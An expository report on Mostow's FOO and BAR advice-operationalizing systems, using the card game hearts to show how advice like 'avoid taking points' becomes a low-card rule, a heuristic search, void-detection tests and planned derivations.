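That is correct for this trick, because a card of another suit can't win and the player avoids points whatever they play. But this is an ideal moment to get rid of the queen of spades, which will give thirteen points to whoever played the jack. The rule provides no reason to choose the queen over the three of diamonds, because whoever translated the advice limited it to a single trick, so the goal never included avoiding danger in later tricks.

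The paraphrase could cause more trouble here if a programmer took it literally and compared ranks without considering suits. The trick has points and the current highest card is a jack. The three of diamonds is lower than a jack, while the queen and ace are higher, so the player would throw away the harmless three and keep the two dangerous cards. Fürnkranz and colleagues don't explain how to compare cards of different suits in their short description, and a human reader would hardly notice the omission.

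### When the player is trying to shoot the moon

The jack and six of hearts are again on the table, and our player is last to play, holding the 4, 10 and king, but this time only three tricks remain, including this one. The player has already taken the queen of spades and seven hearts, worth 20 points. One opponent holds the two of hearts, the only other heart left to play.

If the player plays the king, it wins. The player can then lead the 10 and the 4, and both will win because the only heart an opponent could still hold is the 2. The player will then have taken all fourteen penalty cards, which is called shooting the moon, and under the usual scoring those cards add no points to their score.

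If the player plays the 4 or the 10 instead, the jack wins and an opponent takes three hearts, so the attempt fails and the player keeps at least 20 penalty points. Both versions of the low-card rule exclude the king, the only card that works.

A more accurate derivation would have led to the same mistake, because "Don't win a trick that has points" and the original advice also rule out the king.

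People using the rule would probably discover these problems by watching it lose games. RAND's description of *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement* covers this kind of process, in which undesirable results prompt efforts to learn, diagnose the bugs responsible and repair them. A written derivation would help with diagnosis because people could trace each mistake to a place in it. To let the last player play the 10, someone could replace `low` with a comparison against the cards on the table. To allow the king, they would have to add an exception for shooting the moon to the advice itself and define in FOO's notation when a player should try it.

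## How did the same advice become a search procedure?

"Don't win a trick that has points" was still exact, but FOO's low-card rule lost that exactness by replacing everything the other players might do with one property of the player's own card. A program can instead go through the cards the others might play and work out who would win each time. Mostow derived a procedure that does this in his thesis, again from "avoid taking points", and his 1983 chapter, *Machine Transformation of Advice into a Heuristic Search Procedure*, explains the derivation. Jones uses the procedure as his example of what FOO could make from a piece of advice.

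In computing, *search* means looking through sequences of choices, called *paths*, for one that meets some condition. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to help decide which paths to examine first and which to skip. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe Mostow's finished procedure as suggesting cards that will "definitely avoid taking points" in the current trick. The slots and refinements below are reconstructed from that result and from how heuristic search usually works, so Mostow's own may differ in name and order.

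### Searching for a way to take points

Each of the three players chooses a card in a trick, but the program controls only one of those choices. If it searched for tricks in which its player avoids points, it would find useless ones. For example, its player could play the king of hearts and the next player could cover it with the ace, but nothing obliges the next player to do that.

So the program has to look for the opposite. For each card in the hand, it searches for a trick in which playing that card leads to taking points. One such trick is enough to reject the card. If the program goes through every possible trick without finding one, the card is safe whatever the others do. Writing *y* for the cards that the remaining players might add, a card *c* is safe if there is no possible *y* for which both of these hold:

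- the trick made up of the cards on the table, *c* and *y* has points
- *c* wins that trick

These two conditions together describe winning a trick that has points, so the exact part of the low-card derivation is also useful here. After that, the two derivations differ in how they deal with cards nobody has played yet. The search version changes the goal from "I don't take points" to "I can't take points," a stronger goal that often no card in the hand can meet.

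### The slots in the schema

FOO could start from an existing *heuristic search schema*, a general search procedure with empty slots that a derivation fills in for a particular problem.

The search begins with a path containing the choices already made, which in hearts are the cards on the table. It extends a path with each possible next choice, drops any extended path that fails a test, and keeps the others. When a path is complete, the search applies a final test to check whether it is a solution. The search stops when it finds a solution or runs out of paths.

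| Slot | What goes in it | Simplest setting for "avoid taking points" |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | The options at each step | One card from the player's hand, then any card each later player might play |
| Step test | A check on a single choice | None |
| Path test | A check on an incomplete path | None |
| Complete-path test | A check for a solution | The trick has points and the player wins it |
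| Step order | Which choice to try first | Any order |
| Path order | Which incomplete path to extend first | Any order |

A "solution" here is bad news for the player, since it is a way of taking points.

The definition of a trick supplies the choices. Unfolding `(trick)` gave `(each p1 (players) (play-card p1))`, in which each player in turn plays a card. A rule can match that pattern as a series of choices without using any information about hearts. The same rule would also apply to a description of passengers each picking a seat on a train.

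A person had to write the schema, though, and it contains the whole method for building and testing paths. FOO derived the connection between that method and a piece of hearts advice. That is less than inventing a search procedure, but it is still useful, because someone who knows how search works can easily set it up to look for the wrong thing, as in the example of the king and ace of hearts above.

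### The 9 of hearts and sixty possible tricks

Suppose the player goes second of three. An opponent has led the 9 of hearts, and the player holds the 4, 10 and king of hearts. As far as the player can tell, the third player could play any of 20 cards. Six are hearts: the 2, 5, 7, jack, queen and ace. The other 14 are from other suits, and the third player may play one of them only if they have no hearts.

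With the simplest settings, the program builds every complete trick before testing any of them. With 3 possible cards for the player and 20 for the opponent, there are 3 × 20 = 60 tricks. All of them have points because the 9 is a heart, so only the winner remains to be determined.

| Player's card | Tricks in which the player takes points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of hearts | 0 of 20 | Safe |
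| 10 of hearts | 17 of 20 (all except the jack, queen and ace) | Not safe |
| King of hearts | 19 of 20 (all except the ace) | Not safe |

The program therefore suggests the 4. It could have skipped many of these checks by rejecting a card as soon as it found one trick in which the card takes points. It would then check at most two tricks for the king, because only the ace beats it, and at most four for the 10. It would still have to check all 20 tricks for the 4, because the 4 never takes points. The total would be between 22 and 26 checks, depending on the order, and most of them would be for the 4, which a beginner could see is safe without checking each trick.

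Even the version with 60 tricks is executable, which is all that Mostow and Hayes-Roth's 1979 definition requires. A computer could also run it quickly, so the waste hardly matters in this position.

The number of possible tricks grows when more players have yet to move. If the player had to lead one of the same three hearts, and either opponent might hold any of the 20 cards, there would be 3 × 20 × 19 = 1,140. A whole deal, with ten cards in each of three hands, has (10!)³ orders of play, or about 5 × 10¹⁹, if we ignore the need to follow suit, even when everyone can see all the cards. The person who translated the advice kept the search small by limiting it to one trick.

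### Testing a card before the trick is complete

A beginner sees that the 4 is safe because the 9 has already beaten it. To use this, the program has to check for a winner before the third player's card is known. In its original form the test can't do that, because `trick-winner` refers to the whole trick. Unfolding it helps:

```
; reconstructed, equivalent
(= (trick-winner) me)
   →  (and (in-suit-led (card-of me))
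           (forall p (opponents)
             (not (beats (card-of p) (card-of me)))))
```

The player wins the trick if their card is in the suit led and no opponent's card beats it. Stating the condition this way replaces one test on the whole trick with several tests that each compare two cards. The program can run each test as soon as both its cards are in the path.

The program compares the 4 with the 9, finds that the player can no longer win, and drops the path. That one comparison rules out all 20 tricks with the 4. The 10 and the king both beat the 9, so the program has to keep searching those paths.

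Moving the test earlier removes only paths that would have failed anyway, because a beaten card stays beaten whatever anyone plays later. The general condition is that every path that would pass the final test must also pass the earlier one.

The other half of the final test, whether the trick has points, works differently because a later card may add some. The program therefore can't drop a path just because the trick has no points yet. Suppose the 9 of clubs was led and the player considers the jack of clubs. There are no points on the table, but a third player with no clubs could throw the queen of spades. The program may drop the path only if nobody left to play can add a point card. For example, if the player knows that the third player still has a club, the jack is safe because the third player has to follow suit.

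Once a trick has points, it keeps them, so the program doesn't need to check again. With the 9 of hearts on the table, the trick passes the points test before the player chooses a card.

The program can similarly reduce the third player's choices by generating only the 17 cards that don't beat the 10, instead of generating 20 and testing each one. This moves the test into the choices slot. The search is now almost trivial, because if the list contains any cards, the 10 isn't safe.

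These tests also take time, and a complicated one can take longer than searching the paths it removes. Mostow and Prieditis later studied this problem for ABSOLVER's puzzles and worked out conditions under which a heuristic makes the search faster than brute force. In hearts, the test clearly saves time because comparing two cards replaces building 20 tricks.

### Trying the most dangerous cards first

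After the early test has handled the 4, the order of the remaining choices matters. If the program tries the jack, queen and ace first against the 10, it looks at three harmless tricks before finding one in which the player takes points. If it starts with the 2 of hearts or the king, it finds one immediately.

So a sensible step order begins with the cards least likely to beat the player's card, such as low hearts and cards of other suits. When the trick has no points yet, it should begin with cards that add points without winning, such as a queen of spades thrown by a player who is void in the suit led.

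With the early test and this ordering, the program needs to build only two complete tricks in the example, one to reject the 10 and one to reject the king. Without the ordering, it might need as many as six.

Path order matters more when the player leads, because the program then has partly built tricks to choose between. It could first extend tricks that already contain points and in which the player's card is still winning, because it would take the least additional bad luck for the player to end up with those points.

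Changing the order doesn't change the answer if the program eventually tries everything, so a rough guess about which cards are dangerous is good enough for ordering them, though not for excluding any. The guess only affects how long the program takes to reject an unsafe card. If a card is safe and there is no early test, the guess makes no difference, because the program has to look at every trick.

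### Shortcuts that miss a danger

A search is *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Here a solution is a way of taking points, so an incomplete search may miss one and wrongly classify a card as safe.

If a time limit stops the program after ten tricks and the program treats "found nothing" as "safe", it may be wrong about any trick it didn't reach. The search order then affects the answer as well as the speed, because it determines which tricks the program leaves out.

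Ignoring unlikely cards does too. Early in a deal, opponents usually have a card of the suit led, so a programmer might restrict the third player to hearts when hearts are led. If the only hearts that player could have are the jack, queen and ace, the restricted search would classify the 10 as safe, because all three beat it. But if the third player has no hearts, the 10 wins and whoever played it takes at least two points.

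Other simplifications make the program too cautious. Suppose the player leads the 2 of hearts, and the program considers the opponents separately. Either of them could be void in hearts, so it concludes that the 2 might win. But if the player has counted the hearts and knows that an opponent still holds one, the opponents can't both be void. Whoever has a heart must play one, and any heart beats the 2. The 2 is then safe, but the program can discover this only if it checks the opponents' cards together.

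Neither mistake is visible in the final output, which is just a list of cards. Someone therefore has to know which way each refinement in a derived search procedure can err. If a program sometimes rejects a safe card, the cards it accepts are still guaranteed to be safe, but they aren't if it ignores a possible void. Fürnkranz and colleagues' word "definitely" is justified only if the derivation avoided shortcuts that could let an unsafe card through.

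### How the search compares with playing low

The low-card rule picks a card that is likely to do well compared with the others in the hand, while the search finds every card that can't take points.

| | Low-card rule as Cardiff University prints it | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The player's hand, the suit led and whether the trick might have points | The same, plus the cards on the table and which cards each later player might play |
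| Computation | Compare the cards in the hand | Check possible tricks until one is bad or none remain |
| Guarantee | None | No points in this trick, if the list of possible cards leaves nothing out |
| When no card is certain | Still recommends a low card | Recommends nothing |

In the example with the 9 of hearts, both procedures choose the 4, but the low-card rule takes less work. In other positions, their choices can differ.

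In the earlier example, the player moves last, with the jack and 6 of hearts on the table and the same three cards in hand, so no unknown choices remain. The search examines one trick for each card and accepts the 10 as well as the 4. It becomes exact for the last player without a separate rule.

The search can also use information about unplayed cards. Suppose two tricks remain, an opponent leads the 9 of hearts, and the player holds the 10 and king of hearts. The three unseen cards are the jack, queen and ace of hearts, and the third player has two of them. The search accepts the 10 because any of the unseen cards beats it. It rejects the king because the third player could play the jack or queen. Fürnkranz and colleagues give a version of the low-card rule that allows neither card, since both are higher than the 9. They included the rule and the search as separate pieces of advice in their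 hearts players.

But a guarantee isn't always worth having. In their games, the player with the lowest club leads the first trick. Suppose that player leads this club, and our player is second and has four clubs, including the ace. We'll leave one diamond out of the deck so that each player has 17 cards, which makes the numbers easier. The ace will win the trick, but it will take points only if the third player has no clubs and plays a point card.

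Eight other clubs are among the 33 hidden cards, of which the third player has 17. The chance that none of the eight are in that hand is:

*P* = C(25, 17) / C(33, 17) ≈ 0.0009

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cards from *n*. The chance is about 1 in 1,080. Even if the third player always threw the queen of spades in that case, playing the ace would add only about 0.012 points on average to the player's score in this trick, so this is a very good time to get rid of it. If the rules allow point cards on the first trick, however, the search rejects the ace, as the low-card rule does, because it rejects any card that could take points in even one possible deal.

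The search can't distinguish a tiny risk from a large one. The wasteful version with 60 tricks came closer to doing so, because it counted 17 bad tricks for the 10 and 19 for the king. Those counts aren't probabilities, since a third player who has hearts can't play the other 14 cards. But they suggest that the 10 is less risky, which would help a player who didn't also have the 4. The refined version loses this information because it stops at the first bad trick.

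The original advice causes some of the same problems in both procedures. If the player is last and holds only the king and queen of spades, with the 10 of spades and 3 of hearts on the table, both cards take points. The search recommends nothing, while the low-card rule recommends the queen, so the player takes fourteen points instead of one. If the player can't follow suit, every card is safe for this trick, so the search accepts all of them and gives no priority to discarding the queen of spades. The search also always rejects the winning cards that a player needs to shoot the moon. Looking through more tricks can't fix these problems, because the test at the end of each path is still only whether the player takes points in this trick.

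### The schema outside hearts

Hearts was the main domain for FOO and BAR, but Mostow also ran some tests in music composition. The same schema can fit a task as different from hearts as composing a simple melody.

Suppose a program must write a melody of eight notes from a seven-note scale, starting and ending on the home note and never leaping more than a fifth. Each note is a choice, and the path is the melody so far. If all the rules are in the complete-path test, the program builds 7⁸, or 5,764,801, melodies and then rejects most of them. If it applies the rules about the first and last notes as it chooses them, at most 7⁶, or 117,649, remain. Checking each leap as soon as both notes are chosen removes more. Moving a test earlier saves much more work here than in a trick, because each bad beginning has many more possible endings.

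A program composing a melody also has no opponents. It controls every choice, so it can search directly for a melody that meets the rules and stop at the first one. If it takes a shortcut by skipping some promising beginnings, it may miss good melodies or find none, but it can check any melody it does find against all the rules. In hearts, the same shortcut could make the program recommend a card that takes the queen of spades.

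## How can advice about hidden cards be made computable?

The search for a safe card needed a list of the cards each later player might play, and that list depends on whether the player could be void in the suit led. Mostow's example of advice that depends on hidden data, "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left", asks about voids directly. Here is a reconstruction of it in FOO's notation:

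```
; reconstructed
(achieve (=> (= (leader) me)
             (not (exists p (opponents)
                    (void p (suit-led))))))
```

In English, the advice is "if I am the leader, no opponent may be void in the suit I lead." Its meaning is exact, because everyone who looked at all the hands would agree on whether it was satisfied. The leader can't see the other hands, so Mostow and Hayes-Roth's phrase "well-defined but non-effective" fits this advice.

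Exact rules alone can't produce a test that is right in every deal, so a derivation has to replace `void` with something the player can observe or work out.

The void tests below come from Mostow's 1981 thesis on FOO, as Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase them. BAR's versions may have differed. The transformation steps are reconstructions.

### Remembering who failed to follow suit

Suppose someone leads clubs and West plays a diamond. The rules allow this only if West has no clubs, so every player now knows that West is void in clubs. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this test "Opponent Void (Behavior/Past)" and say that it combines two of Mostow's original heuristics.

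A program can get the same result from the definition of a legal play. It assumes that West's play was legal, unfolds `legal`, and simplifies:

```
; reconstructed, equivalent for a card that is not in the suit led
(legal west c)
   →  (and (in-hand west c)
           (or (in-suit-led c) (void west (suit-led))))
   →  (and (in-hand west c) (void west (suit-led)))
```

West's card isn't in the suit led, so the first half of the `or` is false and can be removed. The remaining expression includes the hidden fact the player wanted.

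That shows West was void during the earlier trick, but the advice depends on whether West is void now. The derivation therefore also needs the fact that no hand in hearts gains cards during play. The winner of a trick puts the cards in a separate pile, so a player who runs out of clubs will have none until the next deal. In rummy, players draw new cards, so the same observation would soon be out of date.

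The program has to watch every trick from the start of the deal and remember one yes-or-no fact for each opponent and suit, which makes eight facts in the three-player game. The test isn't operational for a program that sees only its own hand and the cards on the table, even though that program plays under the same rules.

It gives no false positives as long as everyone follows the rules. At a real table, someone might overlook a club and play a diamond by mistake, but software can prevent this by rejecting illegal plays. It does give many false negatives. If West plays their last club when clubs are led, they are now void, but the program records nothing because they followed suit. It won't detect the void until somebody leads clubs again.

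The program learns about a void only after somebody has led into it, which is the lead the advice is supposed to prevent. If West holds the queen of spades, they will probably throw it at the first chance, so the worst mistake may already have happened when the test starts working. The test is more useful when another player made that first lead, or when West still has hearts to throw.

### Counting the cards of a suit

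The other void test, "Opponent Void (Distribution)", checks whether every card of a suit is either out, meaning already played, or in the program's own hand. If so, the opponents can't have any, even if no one has failed to follow suit.

To derive this test, a program could start by replacing "some opponent is void" with "every opponent is void", which is a stronger condition. It could then unfold `void` and use the fact that each card in the deal is in the player's hand, in an opponent's hand or out:

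```
; reconstructed, stronger
(exists p (opponents) (void p s))
   →  (forall p (opponents) (void p s))

; reconstructed, equivalent
   →  (forall c (cards-in-suit s)
        (or (in-hand me c) (played c)))
```

Only the change from "some" to "every" loses accuracy. The program then replaces the question about hidden hands with an equivalent question about cards it has seen.

It needs to remember which cards of each suit are out, or at least how many. Call the number of cards of a suit that are neither out nor in the player's hand *m*. For a full suit of thirteen cards:

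*m* = 13 − (cards out) − (cards in the player's own hand)

These are the suit's *outstanding* cards, and the test succeeds when *m* = 0. Like the test based on failing to follow suit, it has no false positives if the program counts correctly. It needs only four yes-or-no answers, one per suit, because a yes applies to both opponents.

The test gives false negatives because it requires both opponents to have run out. Suppose West has no clubs and East has five. The advice forbids a club lead, but the test allows it because *m* = 5. Even when the test succeeds, it is usually late, since one opponent tends to run out before the other.

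A small change would catch some of these cases. If only one club is outstanding, only one opponent can have it, so the other must be void. In general, if a suit has fewer outstanding cards than there are opponents, at least one opponent is void. This test would also have no false positives. Fürnkranz and colleagues' paraphrase doesn't include it, but the test uses the same count and is closer to the original advice.

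The order of the transformations determines whether a derivation can find this improvement. Splitting "some opponent is void" into "West is void or East is void" is exact. But if the program then tests each half separately, it can't confirm either one when a single club is outstanding, because either opponent could have it. It would fail to show a void, although one of the opponents must be void. To detect the void, it has to count the outstanding clubs before it considers the opponents separately.

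Counting also depends on how the players deal the cards. Fifty-two cards don't divide evenly among three players, so one card is left over. If the players put it aside face down and it is a club, *m* never reaches zero for clubs, and the original test never succeeds in that suit.

### Estimating the chance of a void

Both tests can miss a void when several cards are outstanding. A player who has seen most of the clubs would still be more worried about leading one than a player who has seen only two or three. Mostow's thesis includes advice that supplies the information for this judgment. Fürnkranz and colleagues call it "Count Cards Out", and it gives a number from 0 to 13 for each suit. Turning that number into a probability requires an assumption about how the hidden cards are distributed.

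The following calculation is an illustration, not Mostow's. Suppose the players started with 17 cards each and have finished nine tricks. The two opponents, West and East, each have 8 cards, so 16 cards are unseen. We assume every way of dividing those cards between them is equally likely.

West's hand could be any 8 of the 16 cards, which gives C(16, 8) = 12,870 possible hands. If *m* clubs are outstanding, West is void when all 8 of their cards come from the 16 − *m* cards in other suits. The chance is therefore:

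*P*(West is void) = C(16 − *m*, 8) / C(16, 8)

With four clubs outstanding, C(12, 8) = 495 of the 12,870 possible hands have no clubs, or about 3.8%. The chance is the same for East. They can't both be void, since the four clubs must be in their hands, so the chance that one of them is void is the sum, or about 7.7%.

| Cards of the suit outstanding | A named opponent is void | At least one opponent is void |
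|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

(With no cards outstanding, both opponents are void, so adding the two chances would count the same situation twice.)

The chance that some opponent is void depends heavily on the player's own hand. Suppose six clubs have been played. If the player holds three clubs, four are outstanding and the chance is 7.7%. If the player holds five, two are outstanding and the chance is 46.7%. "Count Cards Out" gives six in both cases, so a program that used this number alone would treat them the same.

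The assumption that the cards are divided at random is also doubtful after nine tricks. Players who follow the common advice to get rid of a suit will be void in it more often than the table indicates. The cards opponents have played also give evidence about what they still hold, sometimes in a different suit.

For example, suppose four clubs and four hearts are outstanding, and East has already failed to follow a heart lead. West must then hold all four hearts. Of the other 12 unseen cards, West has four and East has eight. The four clubs could be any of C(12, 4) = 495 groups of four. In C(8, 4) = 70 of them, East has all the clubs, and in one, West has them all. The heart trick therefore raises the chance that somebody is void in clubs to 71 / 495, or 14.3%, almost twice the figure in the table.

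To turn an estimate into a test, someone must choose a limit above which the program treats the suit as dangerous. With a limit of 25%, the program would refuse to lead clubs when two are outstanding. If the cards are distributed at random, it would wrongly suspect a void in 53.3% of those deals. It would allow a club lead when four are outstanding and miss a void in 7.7% of those deals. Raising the limit reduces false positives but misses more voids.

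### Choosing among the procedures

| Procedure | What the program must remember | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent failed to follow suit | A yes or no for each opponent and suit | None if all plays are legal | When nobody has led the suit since the opponent ran out |
| Every card is out or in the player's hand | The cards of each suit that are out | None if the count is right | When one opponent is void and the other isn't |
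| The estimated chance is above a limit | How many cards of each suit are out, and how many cards each opponent has left | Yes, unless the limit demands certainty | Yes, unless the limit is very low |

A program can join the two tests that have no false positives with "or", as Fürnkranz and colleagues did in one of their players. The combined test finds every void that either one finds and still has no false positives. A designer may still have to choose between this test and one based on probability. Suppose two clubs are outstanding and both opponents have followed suit whenever anyone led clubs. Neither of the original tests finds a void, so a program using them may lead a club. A program that estimates the chance of a void and avoids suits where it exceeds 25% may not. Both programs follow the advice "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left", and the advice doesn't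 show which program its author would prefer.

One missing piece of information is the penalty for each mistake. Suppose the player takes six penalty points by leading clubs if an opponent is void and none otherwise, while the only other lead always results in two. Clubs are the better lead if the chance of a void is below 2/6, or about 33%. According to the table, the player should therefore lead clubs when three are outstanding but not when two are. If the penalty for leading into a void were thirteen points instead, the limit would fall to 2/13, or about 15%, and the player should not lead clubs even with three outstanding.

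The advice also doesn't cover what to do when every suit looks dangerous. A yes-or-no test doesn't help if it rejects every suit, because the leader has to play something, or if it rejects none, because the player still has the same choice. An estimate of the chance of a void can still rank the suits. If the chance is 46.7% in clubs and 20% in diamonds, a program can follow the advice as closely as possible by leading a diamond, without needing a limit on the acceptable chance.

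Even a program that could see every hand would sometimes play badly by following this advice. Suppose the player leads the two of clubs, East has the only outstanding club, the five, and West has the queen of spades. East must win with the five, and West can throw the queen on the trick. The advice forbids this lead because West is void, although it is excellent for the player. The advice would also forbid leading the two if no clubs were outstanding, but then it would be right, because the two would win the trick and either opponent could give the player points.

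Someone choosing a procedure for this advice therefore needs to know what the lead is for, how harmful a mistake would be, how opponents behave, and how much the program can remember. BAR could offer several ways to rewrite the advice, but the advice didn't include reasons for preferring one.

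## Why were derivations long, and how much human guidance did BAR remove?

BAR's user chose among plans for a derivation. FOO didn't provide plans, so its user guided every derivation one rule at a time.

Once the advice was in FOO's notation, the person had to choose both a rule and which part of the expression to apply it to. For example, early in the low-card derivation, FOO could have unfolded either `(trick)` or `(take-points me)`. Cardiff University's version unfolds `(trick)` first. If it had unfolded `(take-points me)` first, the case analysis that follows would have copied the longer definition into both cases, and simplification would then have removed one copy.

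The person also had to supply facts that a step needed but the definitions lacked. For example, the test for remembered voids relies on the fact that no hand gains cards during play. This is easy to leave out of the definitions because it is obvious to anyone who has played hearts.

Someone also had to decide when to stop the derivation. A player who moves last can follow "Don't win a trick that has points" as written, but the rule needs more work before a player who leads can use it. If the next step was an approximation, continuing made the rule less accurate but let more players use it.

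FOO carried out each chosen step by finding the definition, putting the right terms in the right slots and writing out the new expression. People are bad at this sort of copying, as the reversed arrow in Cardiff's printed result suggests. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, a survey that covers FOO and BAR, notes a strong resemblance to "transformational implementation", Robert Balzer's approach to software development from the 1970s. In that approach, too, a programmer chose each transformation and the machine applied it.

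### Where the steps came from

The five expressions that Cardiff prints make the low-card derivation look like four steps. The reconstruction given earlier in this report takes at least eighteen:

| Kind of step | Where it occurs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolding | `avoid`, `trick`, `play-card`, `take-points`, `take-trick`, `trick-winner` | 6 |
| Case analysis | The two stages of a trick, then the separate cards | 2 |
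| Partial matching | The winner taking a card and me taking a card | 1 |
| Recognition | "The trick has points" | 1 |
| Approximation | "Might have points" and "low" | 2 |
| Tidying up | Dropping the impossible case, merging two cards into one, moving conditions around | 6 |

The steps counted here are reconstructed, and Mostow's own derivation may well have had more. Turning "not both A and B" into "if A, then not B" counts as one step, but a program with smaller rules might need two.

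The unfolding steps are needed because people define concepts in terms of other concepts. A trick has a winner, the winner depends on which cards beat which, and that depends on suits and ranks. A derivation can reach a comparison of two ranks only after unfolding the other definitions.

Small rules make derivations longer. A single rule that equated avoiding points in a trick with not winning a trick that has points would replace about a dozen of the eighteen steps, but writing it would mean supplying the answer by hand. More general rules are useful for more kinds of advice, but each one does very little.

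They also leave expressions that need simplifying. Matching the two takings produced a statement about two cards that turned out to be the same card, and simplifying it took three more steps. These steps added no information about the game, but without them FOO couldn't have recognized that the expression was about a trick with points.

The expressions also grew before they became useful. The number of words and symbols in each one, leaving out parentheses, gives a rough measure of this:

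| Expression | Length |
|---|---|
| The original advice | 4 |
| After unfolding the trick | 13 |
| The winner takes one card while I take another | 15 |
| Don't win a trick that has points | 8 |
| Play a low card | 11 |

The finished rule is almost three times as long as the advice. A program that always chose the step giving the shortest expression would never reach it, because the first unfoldings lengthen the expression. Whenever it did unfold a concept, the highest-ranked next step would be to replace the definition with the concept's name again.

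One way to shorten later derivations is to save a sequence of steps that proved useful as a single rule with the same effect, which Ellman's survey calls *chunking*. In hearts, "unfold the event, split it into stages and drop the impossible ones" would be a sensible candidate. But each saved rule adds another option to consider at every step, so a large collection of them could make the choice harder even as it made the derivations shorter.

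### Why a program couldn't try every sequence

If ten rules applied at each step of a twenty-step derivation, there would be 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer trying a billion sequences every second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

This overstates the problem in one way, since many of the sequences differ only in the order of steps that don't affect each other, such as unfolding two separate concepts. But it also leaves out that one rule may apply in several places, and that nobody knows beforehand that the derivation will end after twenty steps. If some rules undo each other, it might never end.

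Chunking can raise or lower these numbers. If ten saved rules double the number available to twenty but halve the derivation to ten steps, there are 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³. If the saved rules don't help with this particular advice, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, which is about a million times as many as without chunking.

Even a program fast enough to generate every result would have to recognize the good ones, because an operational expression isn't necessarily a good one. "Play any legal card" is operational, and a program that can weaken conditions without limit can easily derive it. A person guiding FOO would see that such a rule no longer served the purpose of the advice.

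The search would be easier if its end point were known. Ellman describes a student who learns hearts by watching a teacher play. Someone has led the eight of hearts, and the teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two, plays the seven. The student explains that the trick contains points, so it is best to lose it, and that high cards are dangerous to keep, so it is best to play the highest card that is sure to lose. The student then drops the details that the explanation didn't use, such as the score and the trick number, which leaves a general rule to play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose. In the earlier example with the jack on the table, this rule picks the 10 and keeps the 4, which FOO's low-card rule didn't do.

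The student only has to connect what they know about hearts with one card the teacher has already chosen. FOO's user had advice but no example, so nothing indicated in advance what the final expression should contain. But the student's method requires a good teacher, and it also requires knowing about the danger of high cards, which "avoid taking points in this trick" doesn't mention.

### How BAR planned a derivation

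For BAR, Mostow used *means-ends analysis*, in which a program chooses each step to reduce a specific difference between the current state and the goal. For example, someone at home who wants to reach another city needs to reduce the distance to it. A train would do that, but it leaves from the station, so the next difference to reduce is the distance from home to the station. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing in the late 1950s, made the method well known.

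A planner of this kind needs information about which steps help with which differences. Programmers often supplied it in a *difference table*, with an entry for every useful pairing. Each new rule requires new entries, and someone has to understand the rule well enough to predict where it will help.

BAR analyzed the transformations themselves, rather than using a hand-coded table, to find sequences that might help with the problem. People could therefore add new transformations without changing the problem-solver, which was useful because the number of rules was likely to grow as people tried new advice.

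The analysis is possible because a rule's pattern shows which expressions it applies to and its result shows what it produces. If one rule produces an expression that another rule applies to, the two may work in sequence. A program can discover this without trying either rule on the advice.

The plan below is a reconstruction of how this could work, and BAR's own rules and notation may have differed. It leads from the advice about void opponents to the card-counting test derived earlier. Three rules matter here, described only by what they need and produce:

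| Rule | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen "some" | Some opponent is void | Every opponent is void |
| Unfold `void` | A player is void in a suit | That player's hand has no card of the suit |
| Locate a card | No opponent holds the card | The card is in my hand or already played |

The difference to remove is the reference to opponents' hands. The third rule produces the sort of information the player has, so the planner starts there and works backwards. That rule requires that no opponent holds any card of the suit. Unfolding `void` gives this if every opponent is void, and the first rule produces that condition by strengthening the original one.

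This gives a plan of three steps: strengthen, unfold, locate. The plan exists in an *abstraction space*, a simplified version of the problem in which the planner ignores details and fills them in later. Here it has ignored the exact form of each expression, and the first two steps don't quite produce what the third one needs:

```
; reconstructed, equivalent to "every opponent is void"
(forall p (opponents)
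  (not (exists c (cards-in-hand p) (in-suit c s))))
```

This goes through the opponents one at a time and says that none of their cards is in the suit. But the rule for locating a card needs an expression that goes through the cards one at a time and says that no opponent holds them. A few small logical rules can turn the expression around:

```
; reconstructed, equivalent
(forall c (cards-in-suit s)
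  (not (exists p (opponents) (in-hand p c))))
```

The third rule now applies to each card and replaces the last line with "this card is in my hand or already played."

A plan that looks good in outline can still fail at this stage. For example, if the players have put a leftover card aside face down, the rule for locating a card doesn't apply, and the planner has to find another rule or another plan.

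Planning in outline saves a lot of work when it succeeds. In the earlier example with twenty steps and ten rules, if five steps are important and each is followed by three tidying steps, there are 10⁵ ways to choose the important steps. After choosing them, the program can work out each group of three tidying steps separately, trying at most 10³ sequences per group, or 5,000 in all. If means-ends analysis also leaves only two sensible choices at each important step, there are 2⁵ = 32 plans to consider. This calculation optimistically assumes that the first plan chosen can be completed, but even several failures would add little work compared with trying 10²⁰ sequences.

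Some of the surviving plans lead to different procedures. For example, a rule that connects being void with failing to follow suit would give the test that checks earlier tricks. BAR left the choice between such plans to its user.

### What a factor of a thousand means

According to Mostow, BAR reduced the number of alternatives by a factor of 1,000 compared with an earlier operationalizer, presumably FOO. (One online copy of the abstract prints the figure as "103" because it lost the superscript in 10³.) The abstract doesn't define an alternative or state how many derivations went into the comparison, and the figure's meaning depends a lot on both.

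If the alternatives were complete sequences of rules, a thousandfold reduction would be rather small. In the illustration, it would leave 10¹⁷ sequences, which the computer would still need about three years to try. The same reduction would come from settling three of the twenty choices automatically, or from cutting the number of applicable rules at each step from ten to about seven.

If they were the options a person had to look through, the reduction would be much more impressive, because most people can sensibly compare five possible plans but not 5,000. BAR's user did select among its plans, so there were presumably few enough left to compare, which makes this reading more likely.

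On either reading, the factor measures how many plans BAR removed, not whether it kept the right ones. A program that threw away 999 out of every 1,000 plans at random would achieve the same reduction. BAR had better grounds for its choices, because it kept sequences whose rules appeared to fit together and help with the problem. To judge how well this worked, we would need to know how often a good derivation survived, how often the user picked a plan that couldn't be completed, and how long the whole process took compared with FOO.

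It would also help to know who the user was. Mostow could probably tell quickly which of several plans would work. A hearts expert who had never seen the transformation rules might have found even five plans hard to judge, although machine-aided programming was supposed to let people state advice in terms natural to the task.

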